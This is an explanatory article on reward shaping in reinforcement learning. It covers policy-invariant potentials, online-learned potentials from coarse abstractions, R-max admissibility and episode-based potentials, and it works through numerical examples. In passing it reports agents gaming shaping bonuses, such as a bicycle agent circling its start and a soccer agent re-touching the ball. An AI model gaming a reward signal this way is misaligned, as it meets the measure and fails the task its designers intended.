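# Shaping potentials updated online from the agent's own experience

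## What is a shaping potential, and why would an agent learn its own?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This takes a long time when rewards are rare, so designers often use reward shaping, which adds extra rewards for steps that look like progress. A shaping potential, Φ, is a function that assigns a number to every state of the task. In potential-based shaping, the extra reward depends only on how that number changes from one state to the next. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that extra rewards of this form do not change which behaviour is best. Their proof assumes that the potential stays fixed throughout training. Later researchers let the agent compute the potential from its own experience and revise it as it learns. This removes the need for a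 person who already understands the task, but it also means that the agent's estimates affect the rewards it uses to make later estimates.

### The task and the agent's estimates

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward for every transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 delayed by two steps counts for 0.81.

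Two functions measure how good a position is. V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s under some policy, and Q(s,a) is the return that it can expect if it first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. A star marks the values under the best possible policy. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook overview, gives the recursion that ties these optimal values together, the Bellman equation:

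Q*(s,a) = expected value of [ r + γ max Q*(s',a') ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s' is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. An agent that had Q* would only need to pick the action with the largest Q* value in each state.

In a small example task, the agent starts at A, can move to B, and from B can move to a goal, where the episode ends. It can also waste time by staying at A or stepping back from B to A. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 1 at B and 0.9 at A. The goal's value is 0 because no reward can follow it.

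The agent does not start with these numbers. Q-learning, the standard method for finding them, keeps a table of guesses and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards its target, r + γ max Q(s',a'). The target includes another estimate from the same table, and updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. If α shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action, the table converges to Q* from any starting values. Agents commonly use an ε-greedy policy to keep trying every action. This policy takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε.

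### Slow learning, and loops

If the table for the small task starts at zero, the first move from A to B changes nothing, because its target is 0 + 0.9 × 0. The move from B to the goal then raises B's entry. A's entry begins to rise on the next pass, when its target is no longer zero. In a chain of a hundred states, value spreads back roughly one state per successful pass. Until the first success, every entry stays at zero and the agent wanders.

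Murphy calls such tasks sparse reward tasks, meaning that the reward is zero for almost all states and actions. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes how slowly agents can learn them. Her group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained agents to balance a simulated bicycle and punished them only when it fell over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Across 40 agents, it took an average of about 500 falls before an agent learned to ride. Randløv attributes this partly to how seldom the agent gets any evaluation. An agent that steers slightly one way, then the other, and back again before falling has no direct way to tell which movement was the mistake.

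An agent given extra rewards for progress can learn to collect them without completing the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave an agent the task of balancing a bicycle and riding it to a particular place. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, collecting the bonus for approaching over and over without ever arriving. Murphy describes a similar case in which a designer rewards a soccer agent for touching the ball, and the agent may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again.

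Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper of the same name, works through an example of such a loop on a row of states without discounting. Every move gives a reward of −1, except the last one, into the goal, which gives 100. Now add a bonus of 3 to each earlier move towards the goal. A step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the pair gives 1, and an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 at the goal. Subtracting 3 from each step back fixes this. A step back then gives −4, so the pair gives −2, as it did before the bonus.

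### The potential form and why it is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a general rule. Choose any function Φ over states, and add to the reward of each transition from s to s' the amount

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. To see why this cannot change the best policy, follow one run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second contributes γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), but it comes one step later, so it counts γ times as much: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. So do those in Φ(s₂) once the third step arrives, and so on down the line, like the sections of a telescope sliding into one another. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the sum out line by line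 and ends with

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the middle term approaches zero as N grows, if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. In a task with episodes, it is zero if the potential of the final state is zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the agent's choices cannot affect it.

The step from single runs to values is short. Take all the runs that start in s with action a and then follow some policy. Each loses the same Φ(s), so their average does too. This holds for every policy, including the best one, and therefore the optimal values of the shaped task are

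Q*(s,a) − Φ(s)

The subtraction removes the same amount from the value of every action in s, so the action that ranked first still ranks first. This property is called policy invariance. The argument works for any policy, so it also preserves the near-optimal ones, as Klassen points out. It doesn't require Φ to be good. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which gets its potentials from an outside model that interprets images and text, relies on the shaped task ranking policies in the same order whether or not the potential is correct.

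Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing further about the MDP, an added reward of any other form may make an inferior policy optimal. This is a strong reason to stay with potentials, but it doesn't address how long learning takes. According to Bahrpeyma's (2026) survey, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, theory has settled when a solution of the shaped task also solves the original, but there is much less theory on when the shaped task is easier.

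The early experiments showed large savings in learning time. In one of them, the agent had to cross a square grid from corner to corner, with a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. The researchers knew where the goal was and reasoned that a step towards it makes about 0.8 steps of progress, so they set the potential to minus the grid distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. They tried the full potential and half of it, and reported substantial reductions in learning time.

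### A fixed potential is a head start

What does the agent actually gain from a fixed potential? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave a precise answer for agents that learn from a table. Take two Q-learning agents. The first receives shaping rewards from Φ. The second receives none, but begins with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Feed both the same sequence of experiences. The correction that the second agent makes is α times

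r + γ max [Q(s',a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

where Q is the first agent's table. Since Φ(s') is the same for every action a', it comes out of the maximum, and the expression becomes

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)

This is the first agent's correction, including the shaping reward. The two tables start out differing by Φ and receive identical corrections, so they always differ by Φ.

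For the two agents to also behave alike, Wiewiora requires that their choice of action depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state, not on their absolute size. Greedy and ε-greedy policies meet this condition, as does the Boltzmann rule, which gives actions with higher Q-values smoothly higher probabilities. A rule such as "explore whenever the best estimate is below 0.5" would violate it.

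For small tasks this makes shaping almost redundant, and Wiewiora recommends writing the potential into the starting table instead. In goal-seeking tasks, starting values below the true ones can make the time to first reach the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while in deterministic tasks optimistic starting values keep it polynomial. A badly chosen potential can therefore slow learning as much as a badly chosen starting table, and the invariance theorem does not rule this out.

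The equivalence has limits that matter for agents that build their own potentials. A neural network has no table to fill in, and Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that setting a network's initial values can be difficult. They also point out that a potential that changes during training is not equivalent to a choice of starting values. Unlike a fixed potential, it can provide information that nobody had when training began.

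### The best potential is the answer itself

Ng, Harada and Russell had a suggestion for what Φ should be: the optimal value function V*. In the small task that means 0.9 at A, 1 at B and 0 at the goal, with these results:

| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |
| B to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
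| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

Both good moves earn exactly 0, and both bad moves lose an amount equal to the action gap, the difference in value between the best action in that state and the one taken. In general, the shaped reward r + γV*(s') − V*(s) equals Q*(s,a) − V*(s) on average, which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) calls this one-step reward the "optimal advantage". The agent no longer has to trace consequences back from a distant goal, because the reward for each move already reflects how much worse it is than the best one.

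Even so, the agent can fail to learn which actions are best. Müller and Kudenko gave V* as the potential to a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the initial Q-values. With every entry at 1, or every entry at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. In the small task, suppose every entry starts at −1 and the agent first tries staying at A. The target is −0.09 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.99, which is better than −1, so a bad move now looks like the best one available. If every entry starts at 1, even good moves have targets below their starting values, so the agent has to work through all the moves. A starting value of 0 converged fast but took much longer to settle, because untried actions tied with the optimal ones. A slightly pessimistic starting value, 0.01 away from zero, removed the problem.

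A more basic obstacle is that a designer must know V* to shape with it, and finding V* is most of the work the agent was supposed to do. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) call this a circular problem in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, and it rules out V* as the potential when there is only a single task.

A rough potential can still help. If Φ is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, about half the true values, moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.05 and staying at A gives −0.04, so the agent's first signal favours the right move. If the two values are swapped, moving gives −0.14 and staying gives −0.05, so the signal favours staying. The agent will recover, because the final move into the goal then gives 0.6 and the optimal policy has not changed, but it will take longer to learn. For an approximation to V*, getting the values of neighbouring states right matters less than getting their order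 right, with a gap large enough that discounting doesn't cancel it.

### Three substitutes, and a loop

An agent midway through training has gathered some evidence about which states are better than others. There are three main ways to turn that evidence into a potential.

The agent can build a coarse model of the task. In a maze with several hundred cells, it might treat each room as a single state, learn from its own movements which rooms connect, and solve that much smaller problem, called an abstract MDP. The value of each room then serves as the potential of every cell inside it. Alternatively, the agent can do without a model and keep statistics on its past episodes, such as the average return of those that passed through a given state. Or it can use its current value estimates, which Q-learning maintains anyway. Adamczyk and colleagues do this with the potential Φ = ηV, where V is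 the agent's latest value estimate and the shape-scale η sets the strength of the potential. This self-shaping needs no additional samples and no separate model.

All three create a feedback loop, though not the same one. If a coarse model or a set of episode statistics uses only the task's own rewards, shaping can distort its estimates only through the data the agent collects. The potential steers the agent towards some states and away from others, so the agent gathers plenty of evidence about the former and little about the latter. A region that looked poor after two unlucky visits may stay unvisited and keep its low potential for a long time.

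With self-shaping, the agent's estimates affect its rewards, and those rewards in turn update the estimates. Take the small task again, with a table of zeros, α = 0.5 and η = 1. On the first pass, the agent reaches the goal and its estimate for B rises to 0.5. On the second pass, the move from A to B earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the estimate for A rises to 0.45, twice what it would have reached without shaping. But the move into the goal now earns 0.5 instead of 1, because the potential of B is subtracted when the agent leaves it. On the third pass, the move from A to B earns no shaping reward, because the potential of A has risen to 0.45. The environment is the same on all three passes, so the rewards change only because the agent's estimates do. If B's estimate had been too high by luck, the excess would have increased the reward for moving to B and so raised the estimate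 for A, while the larger deduction on leaving B would have pushed the estimates down.

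## How can an agent get a potential from a coarser model of its task?

An agent can often learn roughly where the reward lies well before it learns which action is best in each state. Several methods use this by running two learners on the same task. The fine learner works with the original states and chooses the actions, while the coarse learner works with a much smaller number of state groups and supplies the potential.

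### From groups of states to shaping rewards

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a function g that assigns every state s to a group z = g(s). In a task with continuous positions and speeds, a group might be one large cell of a grid.
2. While the agent moves about, use its experience to learn a value V(z) for each group, either directly or by building an abstract MDP over the groups and solving it.
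3. Set Φ(s) = V(g(s)), so that all states in a group share one potential.
4. Add γV(g(s')) − V(g(s)) to the reward that the fine learner receives for each step.

Take a corridor of 12 cells. The agent starts in cell 1, and stepping out of cell 12 takes it to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Group the cells in fours, and suppose that the coarse learner has reached values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the three groups. With γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards are:

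| Step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Within the first group, in either direction | 0.99 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.0081 |
| From the first group to the second | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.081 |
| From the second group back to the first | 0.99 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.0981 |
| Within the second group | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 |
| From the second group to the third | 0.99 × 1 − 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Within the third group | 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 |
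| From cell 12 to the goal | 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

The optimal values run from about 0.90 in cell 1 to 1 in cell 12, so the differences between the coarse values are too large, but their order is right. The agent gets a clear signal at cell 5, before it reaches the goal. Within a group, a step forward brings the same penalty as a step back, so the agent has to find the first boundary by chance. After that, the fine learner's own updates spread the higher value from cell 4 back to cells 3, 2 and 1.

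If the agent were rewarded only for crossings between groups, without the small penalty for steps within a group, the terms of the shaping sum would no longer cancel. The agent could gain 0.081 by entering the second group and step back twenty steps later, when the loss of 0.0981 is discounted to about 0.080, making a small net gain on every round trip.

### Solving a coarse model first

Marthi (2007), in *Automatic Shaping and Decomposition of Reward Functions*, had the agent estimate an abstract MDP and then solve it. The designer supplies the grouping of states and a set of options, which are short routines, such as "walk to the nearest door", that the agent can run in place of a single action. In an opening phase the agent picks options at random. Each time an option o ends, the agent records the group z where it began, the group z' where it ended and the total reward collected on the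 way. Running averages of these records give an estimated reward R(z,o) and estimated transition probabilities P(z'|z,o). The agent then looks for the values that satisfy, leaving discounting aside,

V(z) = max over o of [ R(z,o) + Σ P(z'|z,o) V(z') ]

where the sum runs over the groups z'. It can do this by value iteration, which means starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side to every group over and over until the values stop changing. With a few dozen groups this takes very little computation. The result becomes the potential, and ordinary learning with shaping begins.

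Marthi reports significantly faster learning, but it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the agent's experience, because the designer's grouping can contain a lot of knowledge. In one test, on the board game Othello, positions were grouped by the phase of the game, the lead in corner squares and the lead elsewhere on the board. Burden and Kudenko (2020) point out in *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning* that such a grouping already draws on knowledge of which positions are desirable.

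Because the potential is fixed before shaping starts, the 1999 proof of policy invariance applies to it. But the agent has no shaping during the opening phase, and later experience cannot correct a poor potential.

### Learning coarse values alongside fine ones

In *Multigrid Reinforcement Learning with Reward Shaping*, Grześ and Kudenko dropped the opening phase and learned the potential in parallel with the policy, dividing the state space at two resolutions. In *Learning Potential for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning with Tile Coding*, they applied the idea to tile coding, which lays several slightly offset grids over the state space. A state falls into one tile of each grid, and its value is the sum of the weights stored for those tiles. Updating one state therefore also changes the estimates for nearby states, and larger tiles spread the change further.

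Their fine learner is SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target contains the value of the action a' that the agent actually takes next, instead of the largest value available:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + F + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

F is the shaping reward from the coarse values. The coarse learner uses larger tiles and ignores actions:

V(z) ← V(z) + α_v [ r/10 + γ_vᵗ V(z') − V(z) ]

The subscript v marks the coarse learner's own learning rate and discount factor. The agent makes this second update only when it enters different coarse tiles or receives a reward, and t is the number of steps since the last such update. If the agent in the corridor takes about ten steps to cross each group, the discount per group is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9. A coarse learner that received the full reward would then learn values of roughly 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Grześ and Kudenko divide the reward by 10 so that shaping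 has less influence than the task's own reward, and found that this worked well in several tasks.

Both learners begin at zero, so shaping can only help if useful values reach distant groups sooner than they reach distant cells, as they do in the corridor. With one-step updates, an unshaped Q-learning agent needs 12 successful passes before its estimate for cell 1 changes. The coarse learner needs three before its estimate for the first group changes. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9 per group, its values for the three groups are 0, 0 and 0.5 after the first direct pass, and 0, 0.225 and 0.75 after the second. On the third pass, the step from cell 4 to cell 5 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.225, or about 0.22. At that point, an unshaped agent has learned only about cells 11 and 12.

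Pooling experience also helps, because a visit to any of the four cells in a group improves the same estimate. Grześ and Kudenko (2009) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Shaping and Mixed Resolution Function Approximation* that a more expressive representation can come closer to the true values but needs more training data, because there are more candidate value functions to choose from. Learning at both resolutions together lets the agent use the crude estimates early and the precise ones later. Because V does not distinguish between actions, the coarse learner has one number to learn where the fine learner may have dozens.

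### What the two-resolution experiments found

Grześ and Kudenko tested the tile-coding version on three simulated control tasks and averaged the results of each experiment over 30 runs. Both learning rates were 0.1, both discount factors were 0.99, and the rate of random actions fell from 0.3 in the first episode to 0.01 in the last.

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley gets a reward of 1 for reaching the top of the right-hand hill and −1 for reaching the top of the left-hand one. The fine learner used 10 grids of 9 × 9 tiles, and the coarse learner used 6 × 6 tiles. Over 5,000 episodes, the shaped agent collected more reward than plain SARSA, and its results varied less between runs. Its advantage persisted when both agents used eligibility traces, a standard technique that spreads each correction back over recently visited states. This was a demanding comparison because traces also move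 value quickly. Traces require more computation, since they covered up to 56 past steps in these experiments, while the coarse learner adds at most one update per step.

In the second task, parking a car, shaping made the results more stable but did not improve them. Shaping did help when the researchers doubled the size of the parking area. They attribute this to distance, since knowing the general direction is more useful when the goal is further away. That may be right, but the difference in coarseness between the two learners also changed. In the original task, both learners used 5 × 5 × 5 tiles, so the "coarse" learner was no coarser than the fine one. In the larger area, the fine learner used 10 × 10 × 10 tiles and the coarse learner kept its 5 × 5 × 5. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

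The last task tested the point about actions more directly. The agent steers a boat across a river with a strong current to a narrow quay, and Grześ and Kudenko varied the number of headings it could choose from. Shaping gave a statistically significant improvement with 5 headings, a larger one with 20 and the largest with 40. With 40 headings, the shaped agent at first learned about as fast as an unshaped agent with 5, and it did better in the long run. The gap between shaped and unshaped agents narrowed late in training, and they suggest that switching the shaping off at some point might improve results further.

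### A potential that must not be too low

The coarse model can also keep every state and simplify how actions work. Grześ and Kudenko did this for R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the task and plans with it. R-max counts what happens after each action in each state. Until it has tried an action m times in a state, it treats that action as leading to the highest possible reward, and this optimism makes it explore. After m tries, it uses the observed frequencies instead and plans again. R-max is guaranteed to act suboptimally on a number of steps that is at most polynomial in the relevant quantities.

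Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to add shaping to this kind of algorithm. The guarantee survives if the potential is admissible, which means that for every state

Φ(s) ≥ max Q*(s,a)

with the maximum over the actions a. The potential may be too high but never too low. If it is too low for some region, the agent can conclude that the region is not worth a visit and never gather the evidence that would correct the mistake. Admissibility is thus a stricter demand than the 1999 theorem makes. That theorem allows any potential because it concerns which policies are optimal, while the R-max guarantee concerns how many mistakes the agent makes on the way.

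Grześ and Kudenko (2009), in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, get an admissible potential from the free-space assumption. The agent starts with a second model in which nothing blocks its way and every action has its expected effect. With a reward of -0.01 per step, a reward of 1 at the goal, and no discounting, a cell ten steps from the goal in a straight line has a free-space value of 0.90. If walls force the agent to walk 20 steps, the true value is below 0.80, so the potential overestimates it, as admissibility requires. The agent updates the free-space model with the same experience that R-max uses. Whenever R-max has enough samples of another action, the agent recomputes the potential by value iteration and then plans with the shaped rewards.

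Updating the model can break admissibility. Each expected transition starts with a count of 1, so if the agent tries a move twice and slips both times, the estimated chance of success drops to one third, even if the true chance is 0.8. To guard against this, the algorithm waits until k episodes pass without R-max reaching m samples for any further action, then adds enough imaginary successes to bring each action with fewer than m samples up to m. If the potential was too low, the corrected one makes the agent explore again.

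The researchers tested this in a maze where a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways otherwise, with m = 5, k = 100 and 30 runs. They compared plain R-max, R-max with a hand-made potential based on straight-line distance, the free-space potential without updates, and the full method. Plain R-max collected the least reward. The free-space potential without updates matched the hand-made one after about 50 episodes, and the full method did better than both. All four ended at the same level of performance. This is good evidence that revising the potential can improve on a sensible initial guess, though it comes from one maze, and the agent knew the reward for every transition from the start. *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2010) later presented the method together with the multigrid one.

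### Groups defined by progress through an episode

For a robot arm with 25 numbers in each observation, nobody can easily say which states belong together. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation*, ask people for a short ordered list of subgoals instead. The agent's group is the number of subgoals that it has reached so far in the episode, so n subgoals give n + 1 groups. The coarse update follows Grześ and Kudenko. When the agent reaches a subgoal after k steps, it computes

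V(z) ← V(z) + α_v [ R + γᵏ V(z') − V(z) ]

where R is the discounted sum of the task rewards collected since the previous subgoal. The potential is then constant between subgoals and jumps when the agent reaches one. Strictly speaking, it is no longer a function of the state alone. The same cell can belong to one group before the agent has passed a subgoal and to another afterwards, so the argument for policy invariance applies only if the state includes the count of subgoals.

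In the four-rooms task, a grid of rooms joined by hallways, ten participants each chose two subgoals. With these subgoals, the agent needed an average of 33.0 episodes before it could reach the goal in under 50 steps, compared with 51.8 for plain SARSA. Randomly chosen subgoals did almost as well as human ones, at 36.3, probably because about 65% of the random states lay on an optimal path. A fixed potential of 1 at each subgoal and 0 elsewhere did worst, at 59.6. This potential rewards the agent for entering a subgoal and takes the reward away as soon as it leaves.

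The choice of subgoals mattered more in a pinball task, where the agent pushed a ball around obstacles and only about 20% of random states lay on an optimal path. To get below 500 steps, the agent needed 115 episodes with human subgoals, 147 with random ones and 163 with none. In the third task, a robot arm had to pick up a box and carry it to a target. With human subgoals, the agent reached a 60% success rate about 30 epochs sooner than the baseline algorithm did. Final success rates were 67% with human subgoals and 63% with none, a small difference for an average of five runs. With random subgoals, the rate was 43%.

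Okudo and Yamada also compared their method with an ordinary grouping into three sets of states. The agent learned faster with the ordinary grouping in the four rooms and in pinball, and subgoals did better only with the robot arm. So tracking progress through subgoals seems to be a substitute for a good grouping when one is hard to design, rather than an improvement on it. The method also gave no help at the very start, since every coarse value began at zero.

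### When there are too few episodes for coarse values

Deep Q-networks (DQN) replace the Q-learning table with a neural network and can learn from far fewer episodes than the methods Grześ and Kudenko used. Burden and Kudenko found that the coarse learner then gets too few episodes to learn useful values, and that the resulting potential often slows the agent down.

Their solution is again to build a model first. They group states by dividing each dimension of the state space into equal intervals, then let the agent explore for a while, favouring actions it has rarely tried, without training the network. Each time the agent moves from one group to another, it adds that transition to an abstract MDP as a move that always succeeds. Every move has a reward of −1, and the designer marks one or more groups as goals, with a value of 0. Value iteration then gives each group a value equal to the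 negative of the fewest moves needed to reach a goal. The potential is a constant multiple of this value.

The agent thus ignores the rewards it collected while exploring. Burden and Kudenko first tried averaging them. This worked in Mountain Car but performed poorly in Puddle World, where the agent can cross between the same two groups by going through a puddle, which is penalized, or around it. If most early crossings go through the puddle, the average undervalues the route around it. With a fixed penalty per move, the method significantly outperformed both plain DQN and DQN with a multigrid potential on those two tasks and on Catcher, a game of catching falling objects. The network needed fewer episodes, but the designer had to specify where the goal was, which the multigrid method doesn't require.

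### Which rewards and which data reach the coarse learner

None of these methods adds the shaping reward to the coarse learner's input, but they differ in who collects the data.

| Method | Rewards used for the coarse values | Source of the data | When the potential changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marthi | Task rewards, summed over each option | Random options before shaping | Set once |
| Grześ and Kudenko, tile coding | Task rewards divided by 10 | The shaped agent | On entering a new group or receiving a reward |
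| Grześ and Kudenko, R-max | Task rewards, known in advance | The shaped agent | When R-max has enough samples of another action, or after a long pause in such discoveries |
| Okudo and Yamada | Task rewards, summed between subgoals | The shaped agent | On reaching a subgoal |
| Burden and Kudenko | A cost of 1 per move between groups | Exploration before shaping | Set once |

When the shaped agent collects the data, an estimate that is too low by chance can become harder to correct over time. Suppose the agent is in group A and can go to B or C, which both have a true value of 0.9. By chance, the coarse values are currently 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C. Entering C gives a bonus of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094, and entering B gives a penalty of 0.203. The agent goes to C, learns that C is worth 0.9, and raises A to 0.81. The penalty for entering B is now 0.513, more than twice what it was,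 although the agent has learned nothing new about B.

An overestimate tends to correct itself. If B's value is too high, the agent goes to B, discovers the error and lowers the value. R-max with an admissible potential relies on this difference between overestimates and underestimates. The tile-coding method has no such protection against underestimates and depends on random actions to send the agent back to B. Under the schedule in the experiments, random actions become thirty times rarer between the first episode and the last, so most corrections have to happen early.

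The coarse values also measure how well the agent currently does from each group, which may be far below what it could do. They rise as the fine learner improves, and the fine learner's rewards change with them. Both levels settled together in the tile-coding experiments, but these covered only three tasks and don't prove that this will always happen. Bahrpeyma still lists as unresolved how the speed at which adaptive rewards change relates to the learner's stability, and researchers disagree about whether the potential has to converge before the policy can.

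### When a group straddles a wall

Some errors come from the grouping itself, and more data will not remove them. For example, one group may contain cells on both sides of a wall. On the far side, the goal is one step away, so a cell there is worth 1. On the near side, the agent has to walk 41 steps around the wall to reach the goal, so with γ = 0.99 a cell there is worth about 0.67. If the agent visits both sides equally often, the coarse value of the group will be around 0.83.

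Suppose the agent is on the near side and the first group on the way round has a value of 0.70. Setting out in the right direction then gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.70 − 0.83, or about −0.14, while pushing against the wall gives −0.008 per step. Turning back after setting out gives 0.12. The potential therefore draws the agent to a spot that is close to the goal in a straight line but far from it by the route the agent must take. The fine learner can still learn the right route because it keeps separate estimates for the two sides, but the shaping rewards discourage it from setting out.

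Solving an abstract MDP can make this worse. The agent has seen a move from the detour into the divided group and another from the divided group to the goal. The abstract MDP does not record that these moves started from different sides of the wall, so value iteration joins them into a route that does not exist. With Burden and Kudenko's costs, the start of the detour would get a value of −2, however long the real walk is. Further exploration would not correct this, because it only confirms that both moves are possible.

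Dividing each dimension into more intervals makes the groups smaller, which reduces the problem and gives the agent more detailed guidance. However, the coarse model then takes longer to learn and solve, and in the limit it is as hard as the original task. Equal-sized groups can mislead the agent even without walls. When speed is part of the state, as in Catcher, the agent may take many steps to leave one group and very few to leave another, but the coarse model counts each move between groups as 1. Burden and Kudenko accept that their potential sometimes rewards the slower route and found that it helped overall.

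In *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, Efthymiadis and Kudenko let the agent correct an abstract MDP that a designer got wrong. After each episode, the agent raises the probability of the transitions that occurred, lowers the others, and solves the model again. If the designer included a door that doesn't exist, the probability of passing through it gradually falls, and the potential stops guiding the agent toward it. But the agent can only revise probabilities. As Burden and Kudenko note, it cannot change which groups exist, so it could not split the group at the wall.

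### Who draws the groups?

Later researchers have mostly kept using abstractions that someone supplies. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), the coarse model is a simplified simulator, such as one where a robot moves without noise. The simulator's optimal values shape learning in the more realistic version, and the designer can stack several such levels. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024), Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues also derive potentials automatically from abstractions, and they study the bias that arises when training cuts episodes short. *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (2025) describes an agent that plans over an expert's abstraction while it learns, but leaves refining that abstraction from the agent's own experience to future work.

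Two papers use graphs of states. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) is about learning frequent rewards from directed graphs, which can record that a move works in only one direction. *RewardFlow* (2026) estimates potentials from a graph of grouped states and uses them to reward individual actions of language-model agents. Its analysis considers groupings that preserve the transitions between states. Such a grouping would keep the two sides of a wall separate, since the same action leads to different places from each side. But the agent can find such a grouping only after seeing where those actions lead, and it has seen the least early in training, when it most needs a potential.

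## How can past episodes supply the potential?

When an episode ends, the agent can compare its total reward with the totals of earlier episodes. Several methods turn such comparisons into a potential without building or solving an abstract MDP, though some still merge similar states to count them. However, an episode's total reflects all of its decisions together, so a good move in a failed episode can get a bad score.

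### Scoring a step by the total so far

Badnava and Mozayani (2017), in *A new Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning Agent*, have the agent remember the highest and lowest total reward of any episode so far, R_max and R_min. After each step, the agent adds the new reward to the current episode's total, R_ep, and computes

Φ = 0 if the step's reward was 0

Φ = (R_ep − R_min) / (R_max − R_min) otherwise

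A reward that brings the total level with the best episode gives a potential of 1. The agent stores the potential with the transition. At the end of the episode, or after a set number of steps, it works through the stored transitions from last to first. For each one, it computes F = γΦ' − Φ, where Φ is the potential stored with that transition and Φ' is the potential stored with the following one, and makes the usual Q-learning update with r + F as the reward.

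F looks like potential-based shaping, but Φ depends on more than the state. It depends on how much reward the agent has already collected, which a designer could fix by making the running total part of the state. It also depends on the action, since only a rewarded action gets a nonzero potential. This is more serious because an ordinary potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, whereas this one lowers the values of rewarded actions more.

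The small task from the beginning shows the effect. The agent moves from A to B and from B to the goal, with γ = 0.9. Suppose one earlier episode ran out of time with a total of 0 and another reached the goal with a total of 1. If the agent now heads for the goal whenever it can, and the potential after the last step is 0, the rewards are:

| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
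| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The agent receives the bonus one step early and loses it on the step that earns the real reward. Going from B straight to the goal is therefore worth 0, while stepping back to A and then going to the goal is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the original task these values are 1 and 0.81, so shaping has reversed the ranking. Badnava and Mozayani cite proofs that potentials may depend on actions and on time. But with an action-dependent potential, the agent has to add Φ back to its estimates before comparing actions, and their algorithm does not do this.

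They tested the method on Atari games with a policy-gradient learner, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. In Breakout, the shaped agent learned faster than the baseline over 1,000,000 episodes and ended with a higher score. In Pong, they found only "a little improvement" over 30,000 episodes. An agent that learned both games at once also scored better on average with shaping. They present these results as curves, without a statistical test, so it is hard to say how large or reliable the gains are.

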